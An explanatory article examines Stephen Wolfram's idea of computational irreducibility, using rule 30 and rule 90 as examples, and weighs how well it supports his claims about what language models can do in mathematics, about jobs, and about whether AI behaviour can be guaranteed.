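# Stephen Wolfram on computational irreducibility, AI and his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

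## Computational irreducibility: the idea and how much of it is proved

Stephen Wolfram, born in 1959, is a British scientist who published papers in particle physics as a teenager and later studied very simple computer programs. Wolfram Research (2019), a software company, names him as its founder and chief executive, and the IT History Society's *Stephen Wolfram* lists him as chief designer of the mathematics program Mathematica and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha. The company also sells the Wolfram Language, his main example of a computational language, a formal language that describes things in the world precisely enough to compute with. He recommends that AI systems use such a language, so he has a commercial interest in part of what he says about AI.

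Wolfram's best-known idea is computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can in general find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. The orbit of a planet around a single star is reducible, because a formula can give the planet's position in a million years with about as much work as its position tomorrow. Wolfram suspects that such formulas are the exception. Since 2023 he has applied the idea to AI, including in a November 2024 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. How well the idea supports Wolfram's arguments about AI depends first on how much of it has been proved.

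### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that a fixed rule updates in steps, with each cell's new state depending only on nearby cells. The simplest kind, which Wolfram calls elementary, has one row, two colours and a rule based on a cell and its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and the rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight assigned colours as a binary number.

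Rule 30 sets each new cell to left XOR (centre OR right). Write 1 for black and 0 for white. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Start from a single black cell on an endless white row. The cell to its left has the inputs 0, 0, 1 and becomes 0 XOR 1, which is 1. The centre and the cell to the right also come out as 1, so the next row is 111. Apply the rule again and the middle cell, which now has black neighbours, becomes 1 XOR 1, which is 0. Here are the first rows, next to those of rule 90:

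```
row     rule 30       rule 90
 0          1             1
 1         111           101
 2        11001         10001
 3       1101111       1010101
 4      110010001     100000001
```

The centre column of the rule 30 pattern begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, according to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopaedia. Running the rule for n steps gives the nth value and takes about n² cell updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) wrote that he knew of no method for which the amount of computation grows as a smaller power of n. He had tried statistical tests and neural networks on the column and found no regularity. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (September 2026) still described any improvement on n² as of interest.

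Rule 90 sets each new cell to left XOR right, and it has a shortcut. XOR is addition modulo 2, so two contributions to the same cell cancel. The first black cell passes a copy of itself down to the left and down to the right, each copy does the same, and a later cell is black exactly when an odd number of routes lead to it. A route to the cell x places right of centre in row t contains k = (t + x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "t choose k". The cell is black if this number is odd, and white if it is even or if k is not a whole number.

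"t choose k" is odd exactly when t, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere that k has one. For the cell 24 places to the right in row 1000, k is 512, which in binary is a 1 followed by nine zeros. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000, which also has a 1 in the leading position, so the cell is black. Comparing these ten digits replaces about a million cell updates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works out the same cancellation for a related rule, rule 102, and for any starting row. After T steps, where T is a power of two, each cell depends on only two of the starting cells, and the work falls from order T² to order T.

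The OR in rule 30 prevents this. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the rule is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr, it would be rule 150, and Wolfram notes that mathematicians can give a complete algebraic theory of that rule. With the product, contributions multiply as well as add, and the formulas for later rows grow and show no sign of simplifying.

### From equivalence to irreducibility

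Wolfram expects that nobody will ever find a shortcut for rule 30 because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which he set out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It is the hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. The highest level of sophistication is universality, the ability to carry out any computation given a suitable program or starting state.

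Wolfram argues that irreducibility follows from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. To predict a process faster than it unfolds, a forecaster must be a more powerful computer than the process. But if the Principle is true, nearly everything that isn't obviously simple is equally powerful as a computer, including mathematicians and their machines. The forecaster then has no advantage, and in general must do about as much work as the process itself.

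This argument has a gap, because two universal computers can run the same programs at very different speeds, and many of those programs have results that are easy to predict. Wolfram acknowledges in his 2019 essay that universality means some starting row will carry out a given computation, but doesn't establish what a particular starting row will do or how long a result will take. To imply irreducibility, the Principle must state that systems are equal in how efficiently they compute as well as in what they can compute, which is a much stronger claim.

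Some related claims have been proved. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. If one could, it could be used to write a program that halts exactly when it is predicted not to. Matthew Cook, while working for Wolfram, proved that another elementary rule, rule 110, is universal by building a known universal system out of the moving structures in the rule's patterns. The halting problem therefore applies to rule 110 too, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Some computations also provably have no large shortcuts. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, for a given number of steps, there are problems a computer can solve in that many steps but not in substantially fewer.

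The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture, and so is the irreducibility of rule 30. Nobody has even proved that rule 30 is universal, though Wolfram says he strongly suspects it is. The theorems show that hard cases exist somewhere among all programs and inputs, but they don't prove Wolfram's claim, which is about ordinary processes with simple starting points.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson pressed this point in a *Book Review* (2002) of *A New Kind of Science*. He took the Principle to be conventional wisdom in theoretical computer science, and saw no reason why it should give more insight into hard problems than the field's standard techniques. Wolfram had gone through the Turing machines (idealised computers with a tape) that have four states and two symbols, and found one that takes exponentially many steps to solve its problem. No other machine of that size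 solves it faster, and Wolfram conjectured that no larger machine is much faster either. Aaronson replied that the number of machines grows very quickly with size, that analysing even one can amount to the halting problem, and that the method would probably fail at five states, where nobody knew how long a halting machine could run. An online collaboration settled that question in 2024 (the answer is 47,176,870 steps), but Aaronson's argument still holds, because checking machines one size at a time can never cover all sizes.

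Aaronson also objected to the encoding. Cook's construction needs its input in an extremely complicated form, and the simulation it used was exponentially slow, so universality alone gave little reason to think rule 110 hard to predict. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the slowdown in 2006. Their work implies that a drastically faster parallel method for predicting rule 110 would yield one for every problem that ordinary computers solve efficiently. Most complexity theorists think that impossible but have not proved it. Their result is perhaps the closest anyone has come to showing that an elementary rule is irreducible.

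Wolfram has since conceded much of the general point. In his 2019 essay, he says that lower bounds on the work a problem needs are always very hard to prove, and that almost all the known ones come from the time it takes to read the input. He also offered prize money for answering a question with a plain encoding.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column that rule 30 grows from one black cell:

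1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps of work?

The third question tests irreducibility directly but leniently, since a yes would still allow methods far faster than n². A yes would also settle the first question, because if the column repeated, the repeating pattern could be used as a shortcut.

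The numerical evidence supports Wolfram's expectations. He found no repetition in the first billion cells, and he counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white. But the questions are about an infinite column, so a finite sample can't settle them. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then appears to freeze.

By early December 2026, none of the three questions had an accepted solution. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. In Rule 30, two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left, so two repeating columns would force a repetition that the starting row rules out. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever settles into a single colour. The next case, a column that ends up repeating every two steps, is still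 open. On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a proof that each centre cell is black with probability one half if the starting row is random, but the proof does not cover a start from a single black cell.

Das (2022), in *Rule 30*, proposed a solution to the first problem, and *Rule 30 Resolved*, which appeared online in March 2026, made a broader claim. Neither has won acceptance. Condrey treated the first problem as open in September 2026, and in October the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, in *Rule 30*, listed all three problems as open.

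Decades of failure to find a shortcut are some evidence that none exists, but such evidence can mislead. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was widely believed, says that the logic problem 3-SAT (can true-or-false values satisfy a list of three-part conditions?) needs exponentially many steps. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation doesn't change what is known about rule 30, since finding the column's nth cell is a different problem, and the theorems of Turing, Cook, and Hartmanis and Stearns never relied on the hypothesis. It does weaken any argument that a process must be irreducible because able people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one.

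### Pockets of reducibility

Even if rule 30 is irreducible, it has some easily predicted features, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Counting from the right-hand end, the rule 30 rows above have 1, 3, 1, 4 and 1 black cells before the first white one. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that this sequence continues in a nested pattern. The next three entries are 3, 1 and 6, then the first seven repeat, followed by a 7. Every second entry is 1, and every second remaining entry is 3. We can therefore tell that row 1,000,001 (counting the first row as row 0) ends in exactly three black cells without computing the rows before it.

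The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for a different kind of pocket of reducibility, one that appears when some of the detail is discarded. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they took each elementary rule, grouped its cells into blocks of N cells, and worked out what N steps of the rule do to every possible run of three neighbouring blocks. They then chose a projection, a table that turns each block pattern into a single coarse cell and discards the rest of the information. A projection is acceptable only if runs of blocks that project to the same coarse cells always lead to results that also project to the same coarse cells. When this condition holds, the coarse cells follow their own rule. Projecting the starting row and running the coarse rule for t steps then gives exactly the same result as running the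 original rule for N × t steps and projecting the outcome. When the condition fails, one tries another projection or block size.

Rule 146, for instance, makes patterns that look random. But if we group its cells into blocks of three, and count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a coarse cell (a block) is black only if it and both its neighbours were black a step earlier, so solid black regions shrink from each side at a constant rate. This gives a simple formula, in which a coarse cell is black after t coarse steps exactly when it and the t coarse cells on either side of it all started black. The grouping discards the small-scale texture but preserves what happens to the large black patches.

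Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) uses a search that abandons a projection at the first contradiction. This let Song and Grochow check all projections between elementary rules for blocks of up to seven cells, but they still found none that worked for those 16 rules. It remains unknown whether these rules have no coarse version or only need larger blocks.

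Neither Rule 146 nor Rule 110 fully shows that large-scale behaviour can be predictable when fine detail is not. Rule 146 is suggestive, but nobody has proved it irreducible. Rule 110 has been proved universal, but the predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. It marks only the string 01010, which can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so every later row is blank. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a better example, a 14-state universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. After filling in the blank entries of its rule table, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it into a four-state automaton whose cells never change. The coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure, while questions about the full system remain undecidable.

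So the separation of scales is real, at least if one measures unpredictability by undecidability. Israeli and Goldenfeld used undecidability because they found Wolfram's definition somewhat loose, since it is not always clear how to compare computing effort on different machines. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of complexity in physics, where people usually want only coarse answers. A physicist can give the pressure and temperature of a gas without following a single molecule. Their method gives no way to know beforehand which blurring will work, or whether it will preserve the features somebody cares about.

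## ChatGPT, science and mathematics: what Wolfram said AI can and cannot do

In February 2023, about eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wolfram published *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*. Most of the essay explains in plain terms how a large language model (LLM) works. He bases his claims about what such models cannot do on the lack of any loop inside the network.

### From text to the next token

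An LLM is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-3, the network behind ChatGPT at the time, had about 50,000 possible tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

The network has to estimate these probabilities because counting words in existing text can't supply them. Wolfram points out that 40,000 common words make 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, while the web and all digitised books hold a few hundred billion words, so most possible sequences have never been written.

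A setting called temperature, T, controls how the program picks the next token. The network gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). At T = 1, a token whose score is one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to be picked. At T = 0.8 it is 3.5 times as likely, and as T approaches zero, the chance of picking the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Always picking that token produces flat text that soon repeats itself. Wolfram reports that 0.8 seems to work best for essays, and stresses that there is no theory behind the number.

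To compute the scores, GPT-3 turns each token into an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. Training gives words that occur in similar surroundings similar embeddings, so "alligator" is near "crocodile", while "turnip" and "eagle" are far apart. The embeddings then pass through 96 attention blocks, each with 96 attention heads that work on separate chunks of 128 numbers. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens before it and mixes their numbers in those proportions, so a noun can affect how the network processes a verb many words later. An ordinary layer of neurons then processes the mixture, and the result goes to the next block. After the last block, the network converts the final token's list into the 50,000 probabilities. The longest path through the network has about 400 layers, and computing each new token uses all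 175 billion weights.

Training sets those weights. The network receives a passage with its end hidden and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm uses calculus to adjust every weight to reduce the error. GPT-3 learned from a few hundred billion words this way. Wolfram roughly estimates that a network with n weights needs about n words of text and therefore about n² steps of computation, or 3 × 10²² for GPT-3. After this training, people rated the chatbot's answers, a second network learned to predict their ratings, and OpenAI used the predictions to tune the first network.

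### Brackets and the laws of language

Wolfram tested how well this type of network, called a transformer, learns a strict rule. He trained small ones on strings of balanced brackets, such as (()()). A network with one attention block of eight heads learned little, but one with two blocks and about 400,000 weights learned much more after some 10 million examples. It rarely tried to end a string while a bracket was still open. But in one case where every bracket was already closed, it gave a 15% probability to another closing bracket, which can never be right. It also closed runs of opening brackets correctly only up to a certain length, then began to fail. ChatGPT had trouble with long strings of brackets too at the time.

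He said the network failed because it was "too computationally shallow". But the task is not irreducible, since a running count is enough to check brackets, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. Theorists have also built transformers by hand that handle brackets nested to a limited depth. In Wolfram's test, training missed a simple procedure, which is a different problem from no such procedure existing.

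English is easier, because nearby words usually indicate what can come next. Wolfram concluded from ChatGPT's success with English that writing essays must be a computationally shallower task than people had thought, since a network without loops can do it. In his view, language and the thinking behind it must be simpler and more "law like" than they seem. Grammar supplies some of the laws and Aristotle's logic supplies a few more. Wolfram hopes to find the rest and write them in a computational language, as a "semantic grammar" that would determine which combinations of concepts make sense.

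The first half of this is right. If a device of fixed depth does a task well, then the task has a solution of that depth. But the solution may be enormous, and may not follow from any short list of laws. Wolfram notes that the network uses almost one weight for every word of its training text, so it has hardly compressed that text. He believes a much shorter description exists, but the success of a network with 175 billion weights is weak evidence for one. He also plotted the path a growing sentence takes through the space of embeddings to look for something like a law of motion, but admitted that the result "seems like a mess".

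### One pass, no loop

Numbers pass through the network once for each token and never return to an earlier layer, so each token takes the same number of sequential steps whether the user asks for a rhyme or for row 1,000 of rule 30. If a process has no shortcut, a network of fixed depth can follow it for only a limited number of steps. Wolfram concluded that a language model should hand such work to a tool like Wolfram|Alpha, which his company makes. He announced ChatGPT's "Wolfram Superpowers" on 23 March 2023, five weeks after the essay.

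He was right about the single pass, and theorists have made the point precise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. On standard but unproved assumptions, TC⁰ doesn't include deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

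But a chatbot can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. In February 2023, Wolfram described this as an "outer loop" in which every iteration appears as a visible token, but he still expected that if one gave ChatGPT the rules of a deep computation, "it just won't work".

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much the outer loop adds. In their construction, the transformer writes one token for each move of a Turing machine, and uses attention to look up what the tape last held at the machine's current position. So for any Turing machine, some transformer can do in t written steps what the machine does in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce t written steps on an input of length n in about t² + n² steps. Transformers whose chains of written steps grow polynomially with the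 input can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Chains that grow only with the logarithm of the input add little. The theorem assumes an idealised kind of attention and small changes to the standard design. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be arbitrarily long.

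Other researchers have shown something similar for models that people use. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed it for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) showed it for Meta's Llama 4 with a smaller set of rules. Lewandowski and his colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine into 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two symbols to the end. Then they searched for a prompt that made the model apply every rule correctly. With randomness switched off, the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so checking the 1,857 cases proves that it can run any program, provided that an outside procedure keeps moving the model's window along the string.

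Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, once a suitable code for the symbols had been learned. Universality is therefore easy to achieve, much as the Principle of Computational Equivalence suggests, and it does not explain why trained models are useful. On their account, training makes the computer easier to program.

Wolfram had guessed the formal result in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History*, published in March 2023. He wrote that ChatGPT could probably achieve universal computation "in some formal sense" by re-feeding its own text, if it listed the successive states of a Turing machine's tape at great length. In practice, he thought, it was almost always doing "quite shallow" computation, which was a fair description of ChatGPT in early 2023. In the ChatGPT essay he predicted that it would fail at sophisticated formal logic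 for the same reasons that it failed at matching brackets, and he thought it unclear how anyone could add loops and still train the system efficiently. But from 2024 laboratories trained models to reason at length before answering, and rewarded chains of thought that ended in correct answers. This trained the outer loop, in which the model's text is fed back into it, and left the network itself without loops. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts, and OpenAI said that its model had used no tools.

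This also weakens the essay's more general claim of "an ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". Wolfram reasons that learning exploits regularities and irreducible processes have few, so a system that makes full use of its computing power will be hard to train. But learning to predict a process is different from learning to carry it out. A network would need a shortcut to predict row 1,000 of rule 30 directly, but to run rule 30 for any number of rows, it only has to learn eight cases and apply them reliably. When a model trains on chains of thought, each step can be easy to learn even if the whole chain has no shortcut.

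Wolfram himself weakened the trade-off in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024). He trained grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He switched the rule in one random cell at a time and kept the changes that did no harm, until a grid produced, for example, a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. He could find no mechanism in most of the successful grids. In his view, irreducibility made the training possible by making the grids' behaviour varied enough that the search didn't get stuck.

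Wolfram's advice to use tools has held up better, though the reason for it is now efficiency. A chain of thought gives no shortcut through an irreducible process. To reach row 1,000 of rule 30 cell by cell, a model would have to write on the order of a million tokens, each requiring a full pass through the network. An ordinary program does the same work in a fraction of a second.

### Neural networks as forecasters

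In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), Wolfram answered the title's question "inevitably and firmly no", because no AI can predict the result of an irreducible process without working through its steps. He also gave neural networks several things to predict, to test how well they do in practice.

In the simplest test, Wolfram trained a small network on part of a sine curve, which describes the motion of a weight on a spring, and had it continue the curve. The network reproduced the part it was trained on but failed on the rest. More training barely helped, and larger networks did better but still failed. When Wolfram changed the activation function (the formula each neuron applies to its inputs), the continuation had a different shape but was still wrong.

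For a harder test, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict the bottom half of a cellular automaton pattern from the top half. After training on 32 million examples of patterns 64 cells wide, it got the simple regions right but the complicated ones only "vaguely right". Another network had to predict the whole trajectories of three bodies moving under gravity from their starting positions and velocities. It predicted simple paths fairly well but did worse as they became more complicated. He also trained a network to compress cellular automaton patterns to two numbers and reconstruct them, but the results were very rough even after 10 million examples.

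Wolfram took the three-body failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. But the network also failed to continue a sine curve, which is completely reducible, since a short formula gives its value at any time. Wolfram expected a network trained on many trigonometric functions to continue the curve easily. A failure alone therefore doesn't show whether the process is irreducible or the network was too small or trained on the wrong examples. Success would have been informative, because it would have revealed a shortcut. Wolfram accepted that networks can find pockets of reducibility that people have missed, and he suspected that they had done so in predicting protein shapes.

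The last kind of task was finding a path, which Wolfram uses as a model of proving theorems. In one example, the path starts at the string A and must reach BABA. Each move replaces an A with BBB or a BB with A. One route is A, BBB, AB, BBBB, ABB, AA, BBBA, BAA, BBBBA, BABA. Wolfram first trained a transformer to write out whole routes. It did well for a while and then made moves that the rules forbid. He then had a program list the legal moves and used a network only to estimate which of them led closest to the goal. This version reached BABA.

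### The frontier of mathematics

Based on these experiments, Wolfram expected AI to run into irreducibility in mathematical research, "making it hard for AI to help too much". His reason was that people choose exercises and competition problems to be hard but not too hard, whereas they don't choose research problems that way. He thought AI would mainly help mathematicians write code, but added that future advances might change even his "big-picture" conclusions.

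The forecast failed within about two years. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems for a project called First Proof. Seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems, as Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 question about when a system of polynomials can be inverted. Others had verified the result by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

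Irreducibility never implied that AI would be of little help in mathematics. Human mathematicians search the same space of possible proofs, and they succeed when they find a manageable route through it. The forecast would hold only if AI were worse than people at finding such routes, and nothing in Wolfram's theory implies that it must be.

Wolfram returned to the subject on 28 September 2026 in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*. He now calls AI "unquestionably useful, sometimes very useful", mostly for searching the mathematical literature by theme, and says that at its best it also connects results. A human mathematician may have read hundreds of papers, whereas an AI has in effect read millions and can easily try out many combinations of their contents. But he is impatient with talk of handing mathematics over to machines. He recalls similar talk in 1988, when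 Mathematica began to do symbolic integrals, and says that the result was more mathematics. In his view, great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, which people use their imagination to choose.

Larger results followed within two months. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge published a formal proof the same day, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the start of 2026, according to Pagel. In November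 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, also announced a solution to another of the seven.

These results contradict what Wolfram wrote in 2024 about the frontier of mathematics. They also make the comparison with Mathematica look weak, since integrals were a routine part of the work and the Riemann hypothesis was one of its main goals. They fit his point about connecting results and support his advice to pair language models with exact tools, although the tool is often open-source Lean instead of the Wolfram Language. Language models still miss many errors in proofs and report some that aren't there, according to Nature, so researchers regard translating proofs into Lean as the safer way to check them.

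None of these results tests Wolfram's claim about questions. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture long before any AI worked on them. First Proof likewise covered only the last stage of research, when the question and the framework already exist, partly because its organisers thought a machine's choice of question would be much harder to judge.

Wolfram had taken a similar view in *Can AI Solve Science?*. A network trained on published mathematics, he wrote, will favour "more of the same" and what is "mainstream", so it will tend to miss real surprises. He also held that there is no abstract standard of what is interesting for an AI to discover, because people's choices make results interesting. One of his own examples counts against this second reason. He listed the theorems of basic logic from the simplest upwards and marked each one that can't be derived from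 those before it. The marked theorems were almost exactly the ones that have names in textbooks, so a mechanical rule picked out what people found interesting. Basic logic is a very narrow case, as he notes, and the rule may fail elsewhere.

Wolfram regards choosing questions as part of what makes mathematics a human activity, in line with his wider view that goals must come from people. If he means this as a definition, a machine that asked excellent questions would not refute it. If he means it as a prediction, the test will be whether mathematicians start working on questions that an AI posed.

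## Jobs, control and extinction: the March 2023 essay and his views since

Wolfram proposed ways to govern AI well before ChatGPT appeared. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution*, published in October 2016, he took up the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz's hope of turning law into a kind of calculation. He wanted to write an AI constitution, a set of principles for AI systems to follow, in a computational language that people could read and machines could execute. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, given the same month, he said he thought a language able to express all of law was "within sight". He knew the principles themselves would be hard to write, and in a 2018 answer in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* he said that even "be nice to humans" is very complicated to define.

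In June 2019 Wolfram testified at a US Senate hearing on how internet platforms use algorithms to influence people. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's notice for *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), one question was whether the law should require platforms to disclose or explain those algorithms. Wolfram told an interviewer that November that he had thought some of the proposals made no scientific sense and had wanted to suggest something that might work. He proposed that platforms still gather the posts for users' feeds, but let each user choose an outside company to rank them or to set limits on how the platform ranked them. Congress has not adopted the idea, though since 2023 the social network Bluesky has let users choose feeds built by outsiders. Neither the constitution nor the choice of rankers requires anyone to understand how an algorithm works internally.

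Wolfram published *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* in March 2023 and reissued it as an e-book in 2026 with the same section headings. In it he uses irreducibility to argue that people will always have something to do, that nobody can guarantee how an AI will behave, and that no single AI will end up dominating everything else.

### Endless tasks and paid work

Wolfram argues that even if people automated everything they currently want done, something would eventually happen that the automation didn't cover, because nature and society are computationally irreducible. Anyone who cared about the outcome would then have to act. For example, connecting the world's computers created security problems and a new occupation to deal with them. He also argues that there are endlessly many things to try next, more than any AI could explore, and that no theory can determine which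 are worth trying. He expects people to make those choices, guided by their biology and culture.

He compared this with US census records of occupations, which go back to 1850. Just over half of all jobs were in agriculture that year, and only a few per cent are today. Construction kept roughly the same share for a century and a half, which he attributes to buildings becoming more complex as the work became more efficient. Management, healthcare, education and engineering grew, and computing jobs first appeared in the mid-1950s. Jobs spread over more and more categories, but a dramatic change in any one category nearly always took decades.

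These records fit the idea of a moving frontier, but they come from a period when machines could not do most of the new work. Automatic switches replaced telephone operators, and the growth of telecommunications then created many jobs that no switch could do. Even if irreducibility guarantees that new tasks keep appearing, people may not do them better or more cheaply than AI. If an AI can handle a new security problem for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more, however many such problems arise. People might still find jobs, because computing power is limited and its owners will use it where it earns most, but nothing in the theory keeps wages above the cost of living.

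In 2023 Wolfram listed prompt engineers, who write instructions for AI systems, among the new occupations. But in a March 2026 livestream he said that their work had since been partly automated.

People may still insist on choosing a direction themselves, even if an AI could do it well. But making choices isn't necessarily a job, since shoppers do it without pay and one owner could set the direction for thousands of AI workers. In the essay's survey data on how Americans spend their time, men without paid work recently averaged nearly six hours a day on television, games and other media. People without jobs do find things to do, as Wolfram expects, but they also need an income, and he doesn't explain where it would come from.

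The better argument for paid work is that customers sometimes want a human being. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the economist Alex Imas's forecast of a growing "relational sector", in which people work mainly with other people. Home espresso machines are common, yet there are more baristas than ever. A machine can't take over a job if the customer is paying for a person, but that depends on customers' tastes, not on irreducibility. In 2023 Wolfram suspected that technology would provide substitutes even here, such as game-like design in place of a persuasive salesperson. By March 2026 he was leaving the question open. He noted that passengers have accepted driverless trams and taxis, but he didn't know whether they would accept pilotless aircraft, or whether children need a human teacher they want to impress.

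His forecast for office work has also become more specific. He now expects the middle range of many white-collar professions to "go away", along with writing code line by line, while people at the top use the automation to do more. He compares programmers to weavers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. He guesses that ordinary weavers lost their work and pattern designers prospered, though he said he should check this against the history. He expects many jobs for what he calls "computationalists", who work out what a system should do and leave the code to AI. He also guesses that human choices will account for a growing share of the economy. These forecasts don't include an estimate of how many of the millions of programmers could become computationalists.

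Leaders of AI companies expect the change to come much faster than any in Wolfram's census data. The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* cites a forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within five years. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

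Employment has shifted less than that so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

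A decline of this size fits Wolfram's slow transitions, though a few years of data can't rule out a faster one. His broad categories would also not show what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, since employers can stop hiring young people in an occupation long before its total size changes much.

### What nobody can guarantee

Wolfram argues that if an AI's computation is irreducible, people can't foresee everything it will do, however carefully they draft its rules. He also argues that no list of ethical principles can settle every case, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the AI reducible, but then it can't use the full power of computation. Wolfram adds that nobody can prove that human leaders won't do something crazy either, although people find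 it reassuring that leaders suffer from their own mistakes.

The mathematical result closest to this claim is Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in the 1950s. It implies that no method can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, given any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then, if P halts, sends a harmful command. The second program is harmful exactly when P halts, so a method that could always recognise harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

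But engineers can build a program whose safety they can prove and refuse to run any program without a proof, so they don't have to judge every possible program. For example, a heater controller could run rule 30 for a million steps, read the last ten cells of the centre column as a number from 0 to 1023, and set the heater to that many watts or to 500, whichever is lower. Nobody knows how to predict the setting without doing most of the computation, but the final instruction ensures that it never exceeds 500 watts. Engineers can therefore guarantee some things about an AI that carries out irreducible computations. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems have pockets of reducibility, so his argument rules out a guarantee about everything an AI does but allows guarantees about particular things.

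Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can determine, for every possible AI, whether it is aligned, meaning that its outputs meet a given standard. But they also show that infinitely many aligned systems can be built by combining operations already proved to meet that standard. They want designers to build alignment in from the start and to require that the system always halts. This answers the objection from undecidability, but it relies on a formal standard of good behaviour, which nobody has for a general-purpose assistant.

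Wolfram's experiments from July 2026 support both sides. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, he searched through small Turing machines for ones that add 1 to a number. One three-state machine gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine works up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Testing a few dozen cases would have missed the second bug. But Wolfram also formally proved that some two-state machines add 1 correctly to every number, using mathematical induction to cover infinitely many inputs in finitely many steps.

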